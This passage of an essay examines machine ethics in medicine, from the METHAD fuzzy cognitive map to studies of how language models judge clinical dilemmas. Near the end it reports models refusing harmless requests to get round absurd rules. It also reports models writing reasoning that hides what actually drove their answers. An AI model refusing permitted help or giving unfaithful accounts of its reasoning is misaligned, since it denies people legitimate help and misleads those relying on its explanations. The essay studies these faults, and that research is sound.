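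The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Because some nodes stand for principles and one for the recommendation, the 20 answers cannot each have a node of their own. A link can be positive or negative. Greater decisional capacity raises the autonomy node, and a fall in quality of life lowers the non-maleficence node. Each run goes as follows:

1. The user's answers set the starting values.
2. Each node takes the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplies each one by the weight of its link, and adds them up.
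3. An S-shaped function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
4. The node passes its new value on. The autonomy node, for example, may feed a node for following the patient's preference.
5. The program repeats these steps until the values stop changing, and then reads the output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 strongly in favour. The team counted 0.5 or more as approval.

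A toy version with a single step and two inputs shows how much depends on the weights. All the numbers in it are invented. A patient refuses a treatment that would do her a great deal of good, so benefit is 0.9 and refusal is 1. Benefit has a weight of 0.8, refusal has a weight of *w*, and

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)), where x = 0.8 × benefit − *w* × refusal.

If *w* is 0.5, then x is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the output is 0.75, a recommendation to treat her. If *w* is 1, then x is −0.28 and the output is 0.20, a recommendation to leave her alone. The recommendation changes when *w* passes 0.72. The right weight can't be determined from the arithmetic, so it has to be set some other way.

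### Where the weights came from

The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which nodes to link, and a genetic algorithm then set the weights. This kind of algorithm starts with random sets of weights, tries each set on the training cases, and keeps the ones whose outputs come closest to the right answers. It combines these into a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a common version that starts with 100 random sets and may run for 100,000 generations.

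A genetic algorithm therefore needs cases with known right answers, which are hard to find in ethics. Meier and colleagues ruled out court judgments because courts consider things that have no place in medical ethics, and public surveys because a questionnaire cannot convey the detail of a real case. Instead, they searched seven published casebooks and collected 69 cases of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees. If the book suggested a solution, they used it as the label. Otherwise, the ethicists at the team's institute specified what a committee would most likely decide, so METHAD learned only indirectly from what committees did.

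The team also made copies of the cases, each with only one value changed, so that the program could learn which factors mattered.

### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

The team had too few cases to set aside a large test set, so they split the cases three times, each time using two thirds for training and one third for testing. They trained ten models on each split. On average, the models agreed with the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

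| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
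| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The drop from training to testing is expected. In each run, the algorithm trained on two thirds of the 69 original cases. Those 46 cases were fewer than the links it had to set, so many different sets of weights would have fitted them about equally well. Meier and colleagues think the map would need hundreds more cases.

A coin toss would give 50% agreement, so 75% is a real but modest achievement for such a small network. The figure for futile treatment is not much better than chance. We can learn almost nothing from the figure for mental health, because each test set can have contained only one such case. It is also unclear which row applies to the woman on the ventilator. Her doctors are considering withdrawing treatment (83%), she has an advance directive (75%), and one might call the ventilator futile (60%). The authors say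 the categories overlap.

Agreement also ignores how far METHAD's output was from the ethicists' label. The team counted a disagreement if the label was 0.6 and the output was 0.45, although both were near the middle. They counted an agreement if the label was 1.0 and the output was 0.55, although the ethicists were certain and the output was near the middle. The average distance between output and label avoids this problem, and it was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

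### Treating competent patients against their will

At first, METHAD did badly on cases in which a fully competent patient refused a treatment that would help her a lot. Its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' label. The standard textbook example of such a case is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. If the label were 0.1, for example, METHAD's output could be between 0.4 and 0.7, and the upper half of that range amounts to advice to transfuse a competent adult who has refused. Most ethicists think doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will certainly die.

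Meier and colleagues traced the error to the training cases, many of which paired a good chance of a much longer life and few side effects with a recommendation to treat. The genetic algorithm had fitted its weights to that pattern, and too few cases countered it. In the toy version, this corresponds to a *w* nearer 0.5 than 1. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which the patient's autonomy decided the recommendation. When they later ran the case of a competent patient who refused a life-saving treatment, the output rose sharply in response to the medical benefits, then fell as the effects of her refusal and full capacity spread through the map, and METHAD advised against the treatment.

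MedEthEx got this right from a single example, but only because its designers had built the program around refusals and its ethicist had supplied a suitable case.

METHAD had a node called "autonomy" that affected its output, which is roughly what following a principle requires. But the genetic algorithm selected weights only for giving the right final answers. Nothing in that process ensured that the node would count as much as a patient's autonomy does in medical ethics, and before the repair it did not. METHAD had no way to detect this error. Its designers noticed it in the Jehovah's Witness case because they already knew that competent adults may refuse treatment. In the case of the woman on the ventilator, her family and doctors do not know the right answer, so nobody could have spotted a similar error from the verdict. Inspecting the weights could have revealed it, but only to someone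 with a view about what the weights should be.

### What people decided before the program ran

Meier and colleagues chose principlism because its few general factors are easy to turn into numbers, and because many writers regard it as the leading method in bioethics. They accept that other approaches suit some problems better, such as comparing a case with earlier ones or attending to the patient's story. They also left out justice, because theories of fairness disagree. Libertarians stress free choice, communitarians the good of the community, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total benefit. Health systems differ too. The British National Health Service gives much weight to the cost of each additional year of healthy life, while Americans have traditionally had to take the initiative in protecting their own health. The team did not want to build one country's answer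 into the program, so they left such questions to the user.

This was a sensible choice for a pilot study, but it limits what METHAD's advice covers. If another patient needs the woman's bed, the program's recommendation does not take his needs into account. A doctor would therefore be wrong to treat that recommendation as a verdict on what the hospital should do, all things considered.

The woman's doctors would also have to do the hardest part themselves before METHAD could start. They would have to rate how well her directive fits the decision, which depends on how they read "no hope of recovery". Suppose that in the toy version *w* is 1, "refusal" now stands for how well the directive fits, and the doctors agree on a benefit of 0.5. A doctor who rates the fit at 0.3 gets an output of 0.62 and continues, while a colleague who rates it at 0.5 gets 0.38 and withdraws. They used the same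 program and weights but disagreed about what she meant. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, criticise METHAD because several of its inputs are subjective, so its results will vary with the person who fills in the form.

Her quality of life after treatment is another such input. METHAD lets users choose a questionnaire that suits the illness and encourages them to involve the patient, but this patient is unconscious. Meier and colleagues themselves warn that people who have never lived with a disability tend to underestimate how good life with it can be, so a doctor's low figure may reflect that mistake. In the title of her response to METHAD, listed on PhilArchive, Maya Sabatello (2022) criticizes "the Absence of Disability Ethics" in such tools.

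The form has an entry for how well informed the surrogate is, which helps if one person speaks for the patient. Here her daughter and son disagree, so somebody would have to decide whose knowledge to enter. A remark the patient once made to her son would affect the output only if a doctor considered it when rating something else.

Meier and colleagues recognise a general version of this danger. If a form leaves out a factor that matters, the program will attribute its effect to other factors. In their example, a program trained on a form with no question about lost quality of life would learn to recommend any treatment that extends life enough, even one that adds a year of excruciating pain. They found 20 factors that came up repeatedly in committee discussions, and they say only larger clinical trials could show whether unusual cases need more factors.

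Fixing the weights in advance also makes it doubtful that METHAD balances principles at all. After training, the same answers always produce the same advice, so the map works like a very long specified rule that nobody has written out. The title of a 2022 commentary by Joseph DeMarco, Paul Ford and Susannah Rose, *Implicit Fuzzy Specifications, Inferior to Explicit Balancing*, seems to make this complaint. But the S-shaped function and the intermediate nodes allow the effect of one factor to depend on the others, and METHAD's developers claim that this makes the balancing sensitive to context. A committee can also decide during a discussion, and state openly, that a particular patient's fear of machines deserves more weight than the usual scheme gives it.

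### The ceiling set by committee verdicts

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues doubt that a program like METHAD could ever improve on the people it learned from. They compare it with programs that detect lung cancer on scans. These can outperform radiologists because engineers train them partly on early scans in which radiologists saw nothing but a later diagnosis revealed a tumour. In ethics, no later test can show that a committee should have withdrawn a ventilator. They argue that a program trained only on committee verdicts can at best match the committees.

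This claim is right about committees' systematic mistakes but too strong for their random ones. Suppose a committee gets four cases in five right and its errors come from tired members or an unusually persuasive speaker. A program that learned only the pattern in the verdicts could do better than the committee, because these errors follow no pattern. But if the committee consistently undervalues life with a disability, the program will learn that too.

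The same distinction applies to the first remedy that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest, which is to pool the verdicts of many committees. If three committees are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. But adding more committees does not help if they all share a prejudice.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a program that decided only as well as a committee could still improve decisions when no committee can meet.

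They also worry that the training cases were easy. Most people agree that a temporarily unconscious adult should have a difficult emergency operation if it is likely to save his life, because his long-term prospects outweigh some short-term pain. It is much less clear whether doctors should put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, as in the case of the British baby Charlie Gard. That case is harder partly because nobody knows whether the trade-off from the easy one still applies. A new patient's tumour probably looks much like tumours in earlier patients, but we have less reason to think that moral trade-offs carry over as well from one case to another. The ventilator case, with its 10% chance, is closer to Charlie Gard's than to the emergency operation.

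To get past the ceiling, they propose training a program on a very large number of judgments by ordinary people about short, simple cases. This answers Meier and colleagues' objection to surveys, since nobody would have to read a full clinical history. The program might learn how people respond to intentions, harms, benefits, consent, fairness and personal relationships, and then combine these responses in a long and complicated case. People find that hard because their attention and working memory are limited and their intuitions shift with whichever aspect they are thinking about. But the researchers doubted METHAD could extend a pattern from easy cases to hard ones, and their own proposal also depends on doing so. A larger and more varied set of cases makes this extension more reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

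A more ambitious version, called collective reflective equilibrium, starts with such judgments and brings them into line with moral concepts, principles and theories, revising either side where they conflict. Before relying on a judgment, researchers should check that it does not change with irrelevant details of wording. The process might correct a widespread prejudice, since researchers could reject popular intuitions about disability that conflict with a theory of equal worth. But someone would have to decide in each conflict whether to revise the intuition or the theory, and the training data cannot determine which.

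Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that the program could help in cases with no agreed answer, whether or not it is right. It could show that one set of weights leads to withdrawing treatment and another to continuing it. In the toy version, a committee would learn that its decision depends on whether the refusal should have a weight above 0.72, so any members who still disagreed would know what they disagreed about.

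### A rival model and the reply to the critics

Coin and Dubljević propose the Agent-Deed-Consequence model as a competitor to METHAD. It divides a moral judgment into evaluations of the person who acts, the action, and its consequences. Each evaluation gets a score from −2 to +2, where 0 means that the information is missing or uncertain. If the three scores are all positive or all negative, the overall judgment has the same sign.

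Coin and Dubljević have in mind machines that act by themselves, such as a rescue robot in a collapsed building that finds one person trapped by the leg and another unconscious. The robot might amputate the leg without consent because time is short, or ask first. It might bring both people out at once, or go on looking for others against the trapped person's orders. They want researchers to test scenarios like these on different groups of people, in several languages and in virtual reality, before anyone builds the answers into a machine.

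They also think METHAD is biased towards treatment because it counts an output of 0.5 as approval rather than as neutral, considers consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, and leaves out justice. The treatment of 0.5 can make little difference, because few outputs will be exactly 0.5. Counting benefits and harms separately need not favour treatment either, since the harms count against it. The omission of justice is more worrying, because concern for other patients will sometimes be a reason to stop treatment. The best evidence of bias is that METHAD initially erred towards treatment in cases of competent refusal, although Meier and colleagues attribute this to the choice of training cases.

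The rival model would not help the woman's doctors much. Coin and Dubljević assume that machines would at first decide only cases in which all three evaluations agree, and her case is difficult because they do not. Her daughter means well, people disagree about whether stopping the ventilator is permissible, and the consequence is a death that the woman may or may not have preferred. The model's question about agents could also cause trouble in a hospital. Coin and Dubljević give the example of asking whether a particular person is more worthy of saving, which many doctors would refuse to consider.

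*METHAD*, the project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists more than two dozen commentaries by other researchers. Amelia Barwise and Brian Pickering titled theirs *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*, and Aurelia Sauerbrei and colleagues called METHAD a technically sweet solution to a non-problem. In their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022; abstract on PhilArchive), Meier and his co-authors divide the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and doubts about whether anyone should use such a system.

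*A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) reports only that the map approximates the team's ethicists' answers "fairly well", and suggests using it for teaching and informal guidance. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* quotes Meier as denying that the team meant to build a product to replace human decisions. It adds that they thought machine intelligence was not yet sophisticated enough to risk judging real patients. They did not rule out a larger role for later systems, for instance in an emergency that requires more decisions than hospital staff can make. Meier's *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* has since compared METHAD with chatbots, which can take a case described in ordinary prose.

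## How language models reason about moral cases

METHAD's form had no place for a remark the woman on the ventilator had once made to her son. A doctor using a language model could type in the remark, along with the directive, the prognosis and the disagreement between the children, and ask what to do. The model would return several paragraphs of argument and perhaps a recommendation, although nobody had written a rule or set a weight for such a case.

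### From text to verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and selects one, usually from among the likelier ones. Everything depends on the numerical weights inside the network, which developers set in stages. Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Alignment of LLMs in Healthcare*, outline the usual order:

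1. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The text includes ethics textbooks, court judgments and family quarrels on internet forums, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up how people argue about right and wrong.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the kind of answer they want.
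3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely.

Some developers also use written principles in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used at the AI company Anthropic. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from a list, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace some human ratings. According to the philosopher Seth Lazar in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Anthropic has since replaced its first, rather eclectic list with a much longer document that is the basis for how its Claude models behave.

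Training a language model on a principle makes small changes to a vast number of weights and doesn't create a labelled part like METHAD's autonomy node. We therefore can't tell from reading the principle whether the trained model follows it or only tends to conform to it.

Many recent models, unlike Guarini's small network, also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so this reasoning can affect the verdict. A model might write that "recovery" could mean getting back to her old life, and that sentence would then be part of the input for everything it wrote afterwards. It might also write down a provisional verdict, raise a difficulty and revise the verdict.

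When a case is described in free text, a language model's answer can also depend on morally irrelevant details, such as the choice of adjectives, the order of the facts and the way the question is asked. A doctor's choice of "clinging to life" over "alive" could not change METHAD's output, because its input form had no place for either phrase.

### A refused caesarean

In his 2026 comparison of chatbots with METHAD, Meier discusses a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in 2023. A woman 36 weeks pregnant is in labour, and a complication could endanger her and the baby. The obstetrician wants to perform a caesarean section, but the woman refuses. ChatGPT answered with a paragraph on each of the four principles. It explained well enough that beneficence favoured the operation and that justice concerned both individual and collective interests.

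Meier found serious mistakes in the rest. The chatbot repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal when only her own life was at risk was ethically equivalent to overriding it when the baby's life was at risk too. Meier holds that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter if she alone bears the consequences, but that non-maleficence may outweigh it if the baby's life is also at stake. Many obstetricians would dispute the second claim, but they would agree that the two situations differ.

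METHAD had also mishandled competent refusals at first, but its designers could find the cause and fix it. Nobody can say with the same confidence why ChatGPT blurred the distinction.

METHAD takes numbers and returns a number without any argument, but an ethicist can compare its weights with her own intuitions. A chatbot can take a written account of a case and return an answer with reasons. Its response may include invented facts, and the reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. It may also give no recommendation, because developers often restrict the advice their products give. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reported that ChatGPT did not prescribe an action in the caesarean case.

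Meier would like a tool that gives a definite numerical judgment and justifies it in words. Asking a chatbot for a number between 0 and 1 would not be enough because, as Lazar points out, models strongly favour numbers that are common in their training data. Meier thinks real decisions are best left to people for now. He also warns against assuming that a model's successors will share its faults. That warning applies to his own evidence about chatbots, which comes from a single case and a 2023 model.

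### Popular advice and familiar puzzles

Ordinary readers tend to like the moral advice that language models give. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by a professional philosopher. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell a model's justifications from a person's. They leaned towards the model's judgments in more complex scenarios, but agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written.

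These ratings measure how good the advice seems to people who may know no more about the problem than the person asking. The woman's daughter and son might rate a confident, well-organised letter highly even if its interpretation of the directive is wrong.

Tests with medical content come closer to the ventilator case. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), three language models wrote and answered 1,248 ethically difficult questions, and twelve physicians each answered a random tenth of them. Physicians agreed with models about as often as with each other (57.9% and 55.9% of the time), while models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. The paper presents the models' greater agreement as a sign that they show promise as consultants. But the models wrote the questions, and models trained on much the same text may also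 share the same mistakes.

*Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025) tests language models on realistic decisions about which patients to treat first. All the models except Mistral consistently beat random guessing, which is a low standard for a system that might help decide who gets a bed. They did so even when the researchers varied the syntax or added text designed to make the models misbehave.

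Sorin and colleagues presented five well-known medical dilemmas to 13 language models from 2024, ten times each, and asked for a yes or no answer with a reason. Every model opposed killing a healthy person to save five patients with his organs. The answers were less consistent when a man refused to give up his foot, which contained an antidote that would save twelve people. Most models consistently opposed amputation, but o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasoned before answering, approved it in one run out of ten, and Llama 3.1 and one version of Qwen 2 also approved it in some runs.

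Sorin and colleagues worry that o1-preview favoured the greater good more than earlier GPT models did and was less consistent. Some of their evidence is weak, because thoughtful people disagree about mandatory vaccination and euthanasia, both of which the model preferred. The amputation case is stronger evidence, because a doctor who asked only once might receive the answer that the model gave one time in ten.

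The researchers acknowledge that all five dilemmas were probably in the models' training text. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered some classic dilemmas to see how models respond when a familiar story changes. In the usual version of one, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, and the standard answer is that the doctors should go ahead anyway. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed, but some chatbots still recommended overriding their refusal. These chatbots chose the right treatment but based it on a refusal that had not happened.

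### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, a tendency to prefer inaction to action, which bears directly on stopping treatment. Their first experiment compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. An early version of the paper lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than the people, but they also showed a stronger omission bias and usually endorsed doing nothing.

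In a second experiment, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias again, along with another. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, regardless of which action "no" meant, while people did not. In the published version, the researchers trace both biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, because models without that training did not show them in the same way.

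A hypothetical calculation shows how the two biases could combine in the woman's case. Suppose the considerations are evenly balanced, so an unbiased model would recommend withdrawing the ventilator half the time. Suppose also that omission bias makes the model 15 percentage points less likely to recommend withdrawal, and that the bias against "yes" makes it 20 points less likely to endorse whatever the question proposes. If the doctor asks "Should we withdraw the ventilator?", the model says yes 50 − 15 − 20 = 15% of the time. If she asks "Should we keep the ventilator running?", it says yes 50 + 15 − 20 = 45% of the time, so withdrawal becomes the more likely recommendation, at 55%.

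Even the direction of omission bias depends on how someone describes the situation. Continuing ventilation seems like inaction if the ventilator runs until a doctor stops it. But if the family had agreed to a one-week trial, the doctors would have to act to extend it.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that a smaller change had a similar effect. The study used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and changed only the labels on the options. Even very subtle changes to the labels could reverse conclusions about what a model preferred. The models included Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

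### Grading the argument

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested language models on ethics. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. In 33 papers, researchers asked the models for justifications. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Before judging the ventilator case, for example, a good adviser might ask what the woman said when she signed the directive.

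Snoswell and colleagues also criticize the test cases. Nearly all were short stories in which the writer had already selected the relevant facts. The researchers compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A real patient's file might have 400 pages, with her remark about disability somewhere in a physiotherapist's notes.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to grade each step of a moral judgment: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising gaps in the information. According to Lazar, judges who did not know who had written each answer liked early-2025 models' answers at least as well as people's in twelve short cases. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models' performance fell relative to people's.

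*MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which a model either advises a person or acts on its own. For judging the answers, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each with a weight from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Suppose a ventilator case had three criteria: considers the directive (+3), considers the son's evidence (+2), and treats the daughter's wishes as decisive (−3). An answer that considered the directive, ignored the son's evidence and did not treat the daughter's wishes as decisive would earn 6 of the 8 possible points, or 75%.

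Across 14 reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning written before the answer met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about integrating the considerations and making reasonable trade-offs. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to mention the patients. The Claude models often proposed a "nuanced compromise" with few concrete steps. Scores had almost no correlation with the models' results in mathematics and programming, so those results are a poor guide to how reliable a model's moral reasoning is.

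The same project tested whether models could reason within a named moral theory when told to, using five theories, none of which was principlism. On average, the models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for Kantian ethics and for utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people. A model instructed to apply a committee's chosen principles might therefore apply some better than others.

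In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these results make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write one answer, and a sensible answer leaves some of those things out. When Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the cases, the models' lists covered much more of the philosophers' criteria than their written answers did.

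| Model | Criteria covered by its written answer | Criteria covered by its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also objected to the criteria themselves. The philosophers were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but 44% of the 11,450 that Zhu and Lazar examined were too specific or combined several requirements. GPT-5.4 rewrote these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

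This is good evidence that the models of 2026 know which considerations tend to matter, but weaker evidence that they can reason with them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, produced a list that covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. After the rewriting, even the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have learned a great deal about morality. Another possible explanation is that a long list of general considerations will match most criteria once the rewriting has removed their details. The model that did the rewriting and the model that reviewed it were also among those graded.

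In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items that appeared only in the combined lists of 11 models and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. But 2,559 of the models' extra items concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and Zhu and Lazar admit that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations. The philosophers had slightly more items of their own about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. They were also more likely to mention effects on particular relationships, careers and institutions.

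Zhu and Lazar note that without human answers to the same task, nobody knows whether 60% is a poor score. *MoReBench* contains something close to such a comparison. To check the criteria, two groups of experts wrote analyses of 30 cases, aiming for high quality and about 500 words per analysis. The same automatic judge gave the two groups average scores of 53% and 55%. The models had no such length limit, and a longer answer can meet more criteria. Even so, the models' scores of around 70% for their written answers do not look like evidence that they reason worse than philosophers do.

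Zhu and Lazar accept that their results provide little evidence about whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists, or about messier situations in which nobody has written up the dilemma.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

If a language model advised doctors to respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, it would be correct about a kind of case that METHAD at first got wrong. But many textbooks include this case and its accepted answer, so the model might repeat the answer without being able to apply the same principle to a patient whose refusal no textbook describes.

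Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which requires basing those outputs on morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the distinction matters in practice because competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well. A hospital using a model, for example, will eventually face cases unlike any in the tests. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he allows that later ones might.

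*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The proposed remedy is to write adversarial questions that the model cannot have seen and that steer it towards a wrong answer. One of the team's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A medical equivalent might be a competent woman who refuses a life-saving nasal spray because she once promised her brother never to use anything made by that company. Her reason is odd, but she has the same right to refuse as a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion.

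Haas and colleagues also propose running each scenario many times with different wording and formats. They cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the researchers asked for a brief open response or offered multiple choices. Testers should also vary the content, in some ways that ought to alter the verdict and in others that ought not to. Deceiving a spouse, for example, is more acceptable if it hides a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday. For the woman on the ventilator, a tester might move the case from March to October, which should not affect the verdict, and then add that she tore up the directive last month, which should affect it considerably. A model that passes only the first test may be insensitive to any change in the case.

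The remaining difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and they do not think a clever test can solve the problem.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model still identifies the same morally relevant features in a case after irrelevant changes. Lazar describes similar work in his own laboratory, where his team generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or deliberate distractions. Capable models still picked out largely the same features, but a very small model did badly. This is a better result than the one his group had reported a year earlier from twelve cases. However, it measures only stability, so a model could score perfectly while overlooking a relevant feature,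 such as disability, in every version of a case.

A model can also identify the same features but weigh them differently. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's team included distractions from a recent paper on the subject and found that they had little effect on the lists of features. The two findings are compatible. If a doctor mentioned that she had slept badly, the model might list the usual considerations but then make an unusual recommendation.

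Another of Lazar's experiments examined how coherently models weigh considerations. His team took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, steadily strengthening the feature that made it worth choosing. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times over. If a model's preferences are coherent, making an option better should never make the model choose it less often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had only been pre-trained. Similarly, support for continuing the woman's treatment should not fall when her chance of recovery rises from 10% to 20% and everything else stays the same.

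Lazar's group also tested whether models recognise when a rule doesn't deserve to be obeyed. They asked for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would hurt nobody, and compared the responses with those to requests a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly everything at about the same rate, and xAI's Grok helped almost as indiscriminately. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request, though they too tended to enforce bad rules. A program would need this ability to set aside the hospital's rule about talking again for the patient who lived contentedly without speech. Lazar blames the models' later training and thinks they are capable of better.

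### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

If a model recommends withdrawal "because the patient refused machines", her son may want to know whether the refusal affected the recommendation. Experiments on other kinds of question suggest that he should not rely on the model's explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote explanations that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers in this and other ways.

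Even when a model reasons at length before answering, its written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions given to two models from early 2025. In cases where the model evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, which is a further step removed from whatever produced the verdict.

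There is little evidence on whether the reasoning a model gives for a moral verdict is what produced it. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they examined had investigated this question. *MoReBench* reports that models with better intermediate reasoning tended to give better final answers, with a correlation of 0.47 after a correction for length. But the correlation fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and because it compares models, it can't show whether any particular answer came from the reasoning printed above it.

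A more direct check is to change the stated reason and see whether the recommendation also changes. If the model's explanation lists the directive as decisive, the doctor can delete the directive and ask again. If the model still recommends withdrawal with the same confidence, the directive was probably not decisive.

People might not do much better on such tests. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that omission bias is common in humans and that the models amplified it. People also defend moral judgments they never made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had participants fill in a questionnaire on moral issues, then secretly reversed some statements so that the answers expressed the opposite view. When asked about their answers, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the view they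 had originally rejected. A consultant who explains why she wants to stop a ventilator may likewise be constructing reasons for a conclusion she reached on entering the room.

This reply defeats one argument against machines. If unfaithful explanations and sensitivity to wording proved that a system could not apply moral principles, they would prove that many doctors cannot either. But the reply does not show that these faults are equally harmful in doctors and machines. Different doctors have somewhat different biases, and one may catch what another missed. Lazar observes that people's incoherence causes less damage than it might because institutions and other people hold them to account. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, they may all have the same bias.

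The model is much easier to test than an ethics committee, however. The woman's doctor could ask it the same question two hundred times in an afternoon, reversing the options or removing the directive, without it remembering its earlier answers. The doctor could then disregard its advice if the answer depended on whether the question used the word "withdraw" or "continue".

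## Whether applying a principle requires understanding, feeling or consciousness

Suppose the woman's doctor runs these tests and the model passes. It recommends withdrawing the ventilator however the doctor words the question, and it stops recommending withdrawal when the doctor deletes the directive. Many philosophers would still deny that the model had applied the principle of respect for autonomy. Some think it would have to understand why the woman's refusal matters, and others think it would have to feel something about her, or at least be conscious. An argument for one of these requirements may show something about moral agency, or about what counts as applying a principle, without giving any reason to expect a model that lacks it to make wrong decisions.

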